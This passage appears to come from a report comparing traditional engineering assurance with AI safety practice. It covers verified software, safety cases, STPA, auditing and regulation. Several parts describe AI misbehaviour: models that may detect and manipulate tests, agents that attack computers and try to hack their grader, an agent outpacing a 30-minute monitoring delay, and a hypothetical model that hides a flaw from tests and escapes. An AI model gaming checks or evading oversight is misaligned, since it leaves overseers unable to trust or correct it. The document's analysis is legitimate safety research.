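As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so it eventually drops below cn for any fixed c. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false as well.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. For a million variables, the exponent is still about 0.97n, ignoring the constant hidden in the O and using base-2 logarithms. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts the method will never beat the programs people already use to solve such formulas.

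The main damage was to other theorems. Researchers had proved many results of the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes a long time to solve", including one about finding a large group of fully interconnected members in a network. Similarly, SETH was a major reason to think that no method could be much faster than the standard one for edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. These theorems are still valid as "if" statements, but they no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard. The problems may still be hard, but researchers now need other reasons to think so.

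None of this broke a cipher in use. P versus NP is still open, and practical cryptography doesn't depend on 3-SAT needing fully exponential time. Factoring methods have been faster than exponential for decades, and RSA users allowed for this by choosing longer keys.

Human researchers posted simpler versions of the proof within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification a month later. Simplifying a known proof is much easier than finding one. Still, experts had missed a fairly accessible proof for 27 years, so their failure had been weaker evidence than it seemed.

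### The findings of December 2026

AI had already found weaknesses in particular cryptographic schemes that summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. AES scrambles each block of data in at least ten rounds, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer. Full AES has more rounds than anyone can yet break, and the extra rounds work like a factor of safety.

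Rumours of a bigger discovery spread in November. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, pointed out that a result can shock researchers without letting anyone read real messages, because designers expect breakthroughs and allow for them.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They told the US government before the announcement, and they haven't named the algorithms or released their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies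 plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years early.

Because the algorithms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a security proof covered any of them. If one did, it would not have helped, because a reduction guarantees security only while the underlying problem is hard. The announcement also shows that a clean record can hide weaknesses. The crack in the Silver Bridge took 40 years to grow, but these weaknesses were there from the first day, and people still became more confident with every year of safe use.

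The statement describes testing of this kind as best practice, since "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agrees that confidence should come from withstanding scrutiny and not from the absence of attacks. This standard is better than waiting for a disaster, but it still depends on who has tried to break the system. The post-quantum standards replace older mathematics that has a known weakness with newer mathematics that has no known weakness, but that fewer people have spent years attacking. Goldwasser notes that separate AI-assisted work in November found a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, although it would need computers far beyond any that exist.

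### A compiler with a proof

A software proof can show that a program meets its specification, given assumptions about the machine and the other software around it. It usually doesn't need to assume that some computational problem is hard to solve. Two research teams tested the value of such proofs by looking for bugs in programs that already had them.

The first program was CompCert, a *compiler* that translates code written in the language C into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can put an error into a correct program. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote a computer-checked proof that CompCert's output does what the original code specifies. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) reports that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, of which 76 percent were proof and 14 percent described the compiler itself.

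*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that generates random but valid C programs. The researchers translated each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the answers. A compiler whose version gave a different answer from the rest probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main free compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and translated others wrongly without warning.

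CompCert had bugs too. Six caused wrong translations, all in the part that first reads the C code, which the proof didn't cover at the time. Two others came from a gap in the model of the processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the processor stores that number in 16 bits, which can't hold anything below −32,768. The model left out this limit because its developers assumed that the assembler, which runs after CompCert, would reject such numbers. The assembler did reject them, so the error never reached a running program.

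Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time looking for wrong translations in the verified part of CompCert and found none, although the other compilers had bugs in the same part. That is strong evidence that the proof worked, though CompCert was also simpler than the other compilers and so had fewer places for bugs. The random programs left out some features of C, such as floating-point numbers and recursion, so the tests can't support a claim about those. Leroy later extended the proof to cover the conversions between number types that had caused the six bugs.

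### Three distributed systems

In a *distributed system*, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to agree even when some crash or messages go missing. Events can happen in so many different orders that ordinary testing misses many errors, so researchers have turned to proof. Microsoft's IronFleet project took about 3.7 person-years to develop its method and verify two systems.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of IronFleet and two university projects, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers, lost data or gave users wrong answers. None was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although protocol bugs are common even in mature systems without proofs.

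Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects the verified part to the disk and the network. In Verdi, a crash while the server was saving its state could destroy the saved data, and a specially written request could insert a second command. Three bugs were in specifications. One specification did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once, so a version that carried it out twice could still have passed verification. The last two bugs were in the verification tools, and one of them could cause a tool to report success after the proof checker had crashed.

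| Where the bugs were | CompCert (leaving out crashes) | IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar |
|---|---|---|
| Verified part | 0 | 0 |
| Specification or model | 2 | 3 |
| Unverified code | 6 | 11 |
| Verification tools | none reported | 2 |

Inside the verified part, proof therefore did what its supporters hoped. It removed logic errors that testing finds very slowly, and the remaining bugs were in places where people had assumed something about the outside world. Testers could also use those assumptions to decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

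Specifications are harder to test, because a program can match its specification and do something its users don't want. People find these errors by reading the specification critically or by seeing the program misbehave, so writers of specifications still learn partly from accidents, as the designers of TLS did.

When a proof rests on a false assumption, more proof of the same kind doesn't help. Chapar's proof depended on the network never delivering a message twice, but the connecting code used a type of network message that can arrive twice. To make the guarantee true, the developers had to either filter out duplicates or prove that the system could tolerate them.

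## Which AI safety practices are learned rules and which are derived

CompCert's developers could prove properties of their compiler because they had an exact statement of what it must do. Nobody has written such a statement for a large AI model that answers almost any question and operates other software. Its developers instead describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language, train the model towards it, test the result and add safeguards. They learned most of these practices from experience or borrowed them from other kinds of engineering.

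### Written rules and adversarial tests

Anthropic publishes a constitution, a description of how its Claude models should behave. Trainers can use it as a target, and testers can compare the model with it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a goal of logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for training data or methods that conflict with the constitution.

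No theory shows that training a model on a description makes it behave as described. The support for this practice comes from experience with earlier models, which would lose its value if a new model behaved better in tests than in use. According to the policy, AI may increasingly "have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A written description also leaves things out. Shaw (2026) points out in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that even for ordinary software, clients don't mention expectations that seem unimportant to them or that they hold too deeply to notice.

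*Adversarial testing*, or red-teaming, means trying to make a model misbehave before criminals do. The practice comes from computer security. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. It also wanted an automated system that could find at least as many serious jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters since April.

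The comparison is demanding because the bounty programme had hundreds of participants, but it can't measure how many jailbreaks both the participants and the system missed. The result may also stop holding when attackers get stronger models of their own.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic's policy has four. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that could carry out catastrophic sabotage, and one concerns AI that automates research.

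The research threshold is the most exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, the yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

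To apply this test, someone has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without automation. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The research organisation METR later examined the company's evidence, including unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

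Thresholds work like the load limit on a bridge, and Anthropic tried to add a comparable factor of safety. Its first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. In 2024 the company disclosed that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step, so they could have underestimated its abilities. Anthropic considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improve fairly smoothly with scale, so the practice would not be reliable if they jumped suddenly.

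### Staged release, layers and incident reports

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a model to a few users first and watches what happens. This is a form of trial and error that limits the harm an error can do. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

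The first stage gives weaker evidence of safety than it seems to. If trusted users try a model 30,000 times without serious harm, the 3/n bound puts the rate of harm below 1 in 10,000 uses. The public might use the model a billion times, which could still mean up to 100,000 cases of harm. Trusted users are also unlikely to attempt the worst things a criminal would. The practice fails altogether if a model can do serious damage in the first stage, when only the developer's own staff are using it.

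*Layered safeguards* are the AI version of the nuclear industry's defence in depth. Anthropic's 2024 plan had four layers: checks on who gets access, filters that screen prompts and answers immediately, slower monitoring of what got through, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. The nuclear industry's argument for layers holds only if they fail for different reasons. Two of these layers use AI models to read text, so wording that misleads one may also mislead the other.

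*Incident reporting* lets other developers learn from a failure, as Edward Marten wanted boiler engineers to do, but somebody has to notice the failure first. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that large language models can fail in ways that hide the error in their output. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

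None of these six practices follows from a theory of how training produces a model's behaviour. That doesn't make them bad, since the pressure test for boilers also came from practice. But the inspectors who used that test had a simple explanation of why boilers burst, so they could tell what the test covered.

### How a safety case works

Anthropic's policy used to assign models to numbered safety levels, each with required protections. The current version instead calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, because the company can't yet specify in advance which tests and protections will be needed. Such an argument is close to a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of a safety case, which has three parts.

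1. The *claim* is a statement that can be true or false: the agent will not wrongly delete a customer's record.
2. The *argument* connects the claim to the facts. The agent can delete a record only if an employee approves, and the employee will refuse if the record is still needed.
3. The *evidence* is whatever establishes those facts. Here it is a test in which the agent attempted 3,000 deletions without approval, and the software blocked all of them.

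The test is good evidence that the software enforces approval, but no evidence that employees refuse bad requests. Someone who receives 200 requests a day may stop reading them. Setting out the argument makes this gap easy to see. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI framework for giving evidence but no argument to support the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

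Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a much longer argument of this kind. It makes eight claims about *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The third is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. Four arguments support this claim. They draw on experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way the company trained the current models, and tests of those models. Two of the four support only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

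Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons, but Knight and Leveson's programs showed that it is risky to assume they would. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, both the tests of current models and the good record of earlier models that passed similar tests are weaker evidence. The report also warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

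### Three premises that fail

Lee and colleagues review 112 studies related to safety cases and explain why AI doesn't fit the traditional model. They acknowledge that traditional safety cases already deal with uncertainty and human behaviour, but argue that AI removes some of the fixed points those cases relied on.

Tests done before approval remain reliable only if the system stays the same afterwards. Manufacturers freeze aircraft software once regulators have certified it. But if a company builds its database agent on another company's AI model, the supplier may update the model without notice, and the 3,000 tests will have been run on a system that is no longer in use. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied an established method of hazard analysis to three AI systems and had to add a new class of accident, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards.

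Nuclear and aerospace engineers know what their systems are for, and Jackson and colleagues note that they can specify and bound the ways those systems fail. Developers of general-purpose models discover many abilities after training, and users keep finding new uses for the models. Giving a tested model even one new tool can change what it can do.

Showing that an AI system is as safe as what it replaces requires a measured baseline. Driverless cars have one because governments count road deaths. But AI systems often replace people or software whose safety nobody ever certified. A government agency that wants to show that an AI system assesses contract bids as well as its officials do first has to find out how often the officials were wrong, and it may have no record of that.

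Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, partly blame AI researchers. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written theirs at the end, to justify a release. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through decisions they take throughout development, whereas AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe because they tested it and found no problem. Feakins and colleagues fear this leads to "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision already made.

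Their criticism is fair, and starting the case earlier would at least record why developers chose one training method over another. But it wouldn't remove the dependence on testing. An engine designer can calculate how thickening a part will affect its strength, while a developer who changes the training data usually has to train the model and test it to find out the effect.

### Leveson's hazard analysis applied to AI companies

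A safety case can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that safety engineers commonly list the hazards and then argue that they have dealt with each one. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the leading AI companies described no structured method for making such a list.

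Nancy Leveson developed STPA, or *system-theoretic process analysis*. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each command in the diagram, they ask how it could lead to harm if it is missing, comes at the wrong moment or in the wrong situation, lasts too long, or ends too soon. The method can therefore find possible accidents in which every part works as designed.

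Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They based the company on real developers' public documents and assumed it already had monitoring, human code review and limits on what the agent could access.

One method is to look for gaps in a written plan. The public documents named someone who could expand the use of a model, but no one who could restrict it and no one responsible for reporting incidents or assessing catastrophic risks. Real companies may have people in these roles, but outsiders can't check.

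The STPA analysis found that a correct decision to shut down the agent could come too late if the warning or approval took too long. The public documents suggested a monitoring delay of about 30 minutes. An agent that takes one action a second would take 1,800 actions in that time.

The third method looks at how small, ordinary variations add up. When the company upgrades the agent, the monitors may still be tuned to the old model. Reviewers read the agent's explanation of its code, so they tend to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently. The agent also writes some of the tests and documentation that reviewers later use to decide what looks normal.

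These hazards are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them occurs at a real company, and they expect that other analysts would produce a different list. The third method also assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the controls, so it doesn't cover an agent that tries to evade them. The study found problems that tests of the model alone would miss, but that was almost certain because the problems involve staff and procedures. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether experienced managers would have found the same problems without the method.

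The best evidence that STPA finds real problems comes from a pilot at Google that Mylius cites. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a computer service, and Google judged that an analysis done at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made that judgement in hindsight, and the service was conventional software.

### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

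Probabilistic risk assessment, the method of the Reactor Safety Study, has been harder to transfer to AI. It works best for cyberattacks, because security researchers have catalogued the usual steps of an attack and collected data on them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the harm that attackers cause without AI, then uses AI models' scores on ability tests to estimate how much AI changes each factor in that estimate. Experts provided some of the estimates, and language models provided others.

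*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compared the two sets of estimates. It also tested the language model for contradictions and concluded that it was internally consistent. Consistent estimates can still all be wrong in the same direction, and checking their accuracy would require data on attacks that have not happened yet.

Carlucci and colleagues decided against such a calculation for loss of human control over AI. They had no agreed list of steps leading to that loss, no reliable measure of how models tend to behave, and no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate.

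*Dark Speculation* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts can't list the possible outcomes. The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study made a similar objection but still recommended the method for setting priorities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. Assessors work through a structured list of a system's abilities and knowledge and trace how each could lead to harm. They then write down their assumptions and place each risk in a broad band, which is easier to defend than an exact probability.

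Engineers increasingly ask AI to write these hazard analyses. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands ChatGPT-4 listed for an STPA. Newer models are probably more accurate, but nobody can verify that a list of hazards is complete before the system is used. Siddique worries more that engineers who start from an AI's list will spend their time checking it and think less about what it left out. Writing their own list first would reduce this effect.

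*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) applies STPA to the AI tools themselves. The hazards it identifies include a tool emailing a report that still contains unresolved errors and a tampered system description steering the analysis.

### Lessons about organisations

Control engineers can often prove that a machine will stay stable because they have equations that describe it. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) explains that these methods don't transfer directly to a neural network, whose behaviour comes from data rather than equations an engineer wrote down.

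*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers can still learn a great deal from older industries, because many disasters had organisational causes. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the weak seal that destroyed it, but the organisation did not act on this knowledge. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX 8 airliner was safe because it had worked well on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots weren't told about, and fatal crashes followed.

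Boeing extrapolated from a good track record, and an AI company could make the same mistake when it moves a model from chat to hospital use. Even without a theory of neural networks, the company can see that it should ask what has changed and give whoever asks the authority to delay the launch. The strongest reason to think that organisational lessons transfer is that they concern deadlines, incentives and unreported problems, all of which AI companies have.

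Like Sibly and Walker with bridges, Kroll and colleagues chose famous disasters and did not count organisations that had the same faults but had no disaster. Their lessons also can't show whether a particular model will deceive its testers, because a well-run company that reports its results promptly and honestly would still report the wrong answer if its test was poor.

### From company policies to law

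Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In this report's terms, heuristic practices became best practices in less than three years. The table's details on state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, both published in 2026.

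| Rule | Start | Main requirements for large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
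| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Under the first deadlines, the companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Board reviews are also due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

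On this timetable, the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The laws have a similar gap, as the American boiler law of 1838 did. Jackson and colleagues point out that California and the European Union ask developers to assess serious risks but largely leave the method undefined. The European code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but there is no consensus on what those are.

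### What an auditor can check

An auditor can most easily check whether a company followed its own procedures. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year, and under its policy the review will cover compliance, "not substantive outcomes".

A company can follow its procedures and still cause a disaster. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Shaw's summary of the company's first explanation, CrowdStrike had validated its last code release in February, and the July release contained only data. An auditor who checked whether CrowdStrike validated its code would have found nothing wrong.

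Auditors can also check a company's reasoning, as METR did when it disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. To do this, they need access to unpublished evidence and the freedom to disagree with the company that hired them.

A third option is to measure whether the controls still work. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the agents' activity the company monitors, how long it takes to act on an alert, how much AI-written code each reviewer must read, and how many exceptions to the rules have accumulated. They would give auditors the full figures and publish only summaries, so that attackers can't use the details.

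An auditor could also run a test more like a boiler test by secretly planting 300 harmful actions among an agent's ordinary work. If the monitors catch all of them, the 3/n bound puts the miss rate below 1 percent. That result covers only the kinds of action the auditor planted, and it is no longer valid once the company changes the model.

None of these checks shows that following the rule makes a disaster less likely. Shaw complains that even for ordinary software, engineers have no systematic understanding of which assurance methods are worth more than others. Kroll and colleagues describe much model-focused auditing as an unvalidated ritual. An auditor who certifies compliance with a learned rule can report that the company does what careful companies do, but can't estimate the probability of harm from that.

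### Should governments write the rules now?

The best argument for waiting is that a law can lock in a bad rule. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026, and several changed the thresholds. A statute that copied one version would soon have been out of date, and companies might have kept following it because the law required it.

But a company can also rewrite a voluntary rule when the rule becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep its own models' risk acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment, on the grounds that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that this broke promises people had based important decisions on. GovAI thinks being honest about such constraints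 is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Both can be right, and together they support making such rules law, because a rule that binds every developer removes the competitive reason for dropping it. Anthropic concludes in the policy that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern all the leading developers.

Legislators also don't have to settle every rule at once. Nobody knows where the threshold for automated research should be, but a duty to report incidents, keep logs and admit auditors would be useful wherever that turns out to be. It would also produce the records needed for a later rule, the kind of records Marten lacked for many boiler explosions.

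## Whether advanced AI can be made safe by trial and error

Incident reports help only if somebody is still in a position to use them. Some researchers think that a sufficiently capable AI could cause a failure that nobody could correct afterwards, and that developers therefore need a theory of how such systems behave before they build one. Different writers defend different parts of this view. Put together, their argument has five premises:

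1. Some failures of advanced AI could not be repaired.
2. The conditions that matter will differ from those of any safe test.
3. Rules learned in one set of conditions do not reliably survive such a change.
4. Theory is what allows people to extrapolate to the new conditions.
5. Researchers can develop enough theory in time.

The first four premises imply only that trial and error is not enough. If they are true but no one can develop the theory in time, the argument supports waiting, or not building the AI at all.

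### Failures that nobody can repair

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He warned against "trial without error", a policy under which nobody may try anything new until they can show it is safe. Under such a policy, people make fewer mistakes but also find and correct fewer. Wildavsky also argued that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, and that people who no longer face an old danger may be more vulnerable when conditions change.

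The history of boilers supports him up to a point, but his argument assumes that somebody can still learn from the mistake. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, list reasons why this assumption may fail for environmental dangers. A single trial may expose the whole planet, as with gases that damage the ozone layer. The harm may be irreversible, as when waste contaminates groundwater that takes centuries to recover. The evidence may also come late. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.

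Morone and Woodhouse found that no catastrophe had occurred and that American regulators had used surprisingly sensible methods, though they had expected to find that the regulators had done badly. Even trial and error had worked better than they expected. For example, beekeepers noticed dead bees soon after farmers began spraying pesticides in the 1870s, and by the 1890s advisers were telling farmers not to spray until their trees had finished blossoming. Morone and Woodhouse admit that luck may explain part of the record and that some harm may not have appeared yet.

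Morone and Woodhouse's model case is research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s the US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and allowed the rest only if laboratories contained the organisms and used ones that were unlikely to establish themselves outside. Researchers tested worst cases, and regulators relaxed the rules as reassuring results came in. Nuclear rules became stricter over the same period. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the risks themselves, because gene splicing was easier to contain and test.

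People can use trial and error on a dangerous technology if the errors are contained. AI developers apply this idea when they run a model in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. But unlike a bacterium in a laboratory, a capable AI agent might search for weaknesses in its containment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think containment will fail. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into the time before an AI becomes able to kill everyone and the time after. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second. An online supplement to the book, *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, adds that an immature field can't make good use of warnings. Its example is the *Titan*, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. The owner,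 OceanGate, had fitted sensors to measure strain in the carbon-fibre hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a permanent change. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with a mature theory of such hulls, the company would have known which readings were dangerous.

The *Titan* supports Yudkowsky and Soares's case less well than they suggest. In 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that it could fail within milliseconds. He refused to authorise crewed tests until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and the company fired him. A simple rule would probably have saved the passengers without any new theory. After a permanent change in strain, OceanGate would have had to stop diving until a scan showed the hull was sound.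 Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the aftermath is stronger. Experts could examine the wreckage and work out why the hull had failed, but after an AI catastrophe there might be no experts left, and any who survived would not know what the AI had been thinking.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that humanity could survive a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with harmful goals, because the damage it could do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea with its present weapons might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Similarly, well-behaved AI systems with most of the world's computing power could find and block attacks by harmful ones.

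This works only if the defending systems don't share the attacker's flaw. If developers train all of these systems by similar methods, they may fail together, as Knight and Leveson's independently written programs did. Barak also grants that people would not survive a hostile superintelligence that had no rivals. He therefore accepts that an irreparable failure is possible, but disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely it is.

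### The circuit that became a radio

Soares argued in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that tests can leave out whatever matters most. His example is a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell designed an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. They used a program that imitates natural selection by trying out many designs, keeping the best and varying them. One successful design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without using the capacitors that a human engineer would rely on.

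The circuit met the program's requirements, but it would have stopped working in a room without a computer. Engineers testing designs on a simulated board would have simulated only the features they considered relevant, which would not have included radio signals. Soares concluded that extensive testing is "essential, but not sufficient", and that developers must also understand how a search process finds its solutions.

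Moving the circuit to another room would have revealed, without any theory, that it relied on the nearby computer. Varying the conditions of a test is an easy safeguard, but a tester has to realize that the computer could matter. If the surroundings have 30 features that can each be present or absent, there are over a billion combinations, too many to try. A tester who knows that wires pick up radio signals knows which combinations to try first.

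Joshua Achiam of OpenAI put more trust in ordinary engineering. In posts on Twitter in 2021 and 2022, he called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the "dumbest mistakes" very smart people had ever made. He wanted developers to write hundreds of pages specifying how an AI should behave in each application and how much error was acceptable.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* His former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, which flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. The component worked the first time, although they couldn't test it there beforehand. They knew exactly what it had to do and what conditions it would meet, and they had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. In the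 laboratory, they exposed such equipment to heat, vacuum, vibration and radiation, and compared many measurements with the models to find anything the models had left out.

Byrnes and Achiam therefore agree that these practices are good, but disagree about whether AI developers can adopt them without deeply understanding their systems. Byrnes argues that nobody can write a full specification for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, because the AI's value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. In 1994 nobody could have told Jeff Bezos how to run a cloud computing business, since the business didn't exist.

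A list of prohibitions looks easier to write, and it gives testers something definite to check. Leveson's hazard analysis likewise starts from the outcomes people want to prevent. But the list may not make the AI easier to build. Byrnes argues that a capable AI would find loopholes if it obeyed only the letter of the list, and that if it reliably obeyed the spirit, 300 pages would be no better than one line reading "Don't do bad things". This gives too little weight to the list's use in testing, though Byrnes is right that checking the list in a sandbox doesn't show that the AI will obey it elsewhere.

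Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, deny in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there will be a sharp gap between safe tests and dangerous use. They point out that many levels of power lie between an agent with none and one that could take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it can't conquer anyone. They argue that AI systems will pass through these levels too, and that developers will be able to observe problems and correct them. They say this has already worked for OpenAI's models, which became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

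Byrnes compares this plan to testing whether a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere by exploding one a tenth of the size, then one a fifth of the size. If the effect has a threshold, the first test to reveal it will also cause the disaster. Small tests can still help if something measurable changes before the threshold and somebody knows what to measure. At Tacoma Narrows, for example, an engineer who understood flutter could have measured how quickly the bridge's twisting died away in a light wind.

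An incident in 2026 gives each side some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes how a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers without being asked to and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar flaws could take over computers across the entire internet.

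Serious misbehaviour had appeared at a scale people could survive and study, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But this came after years of releasing and patching models. Agents that could be controlled in ordinary use had not stayed controllable when a large group of them worked together.

### Improving one step at a time

According to the essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, even an easy problem could be fatal if the last step allows no corrections. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and such pumps needed no brakes. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot left brakes out of the steam-powered vehicle he built in 1769 and allegedly crashed it into a wall. In the essay's hypothetical example, developers find and correct every flaw in one AI model, then build a much more capable one. The new model has a flaw that a little tinkering could fix, but it hides the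 flaw from their tests and escapes before they can fix it.

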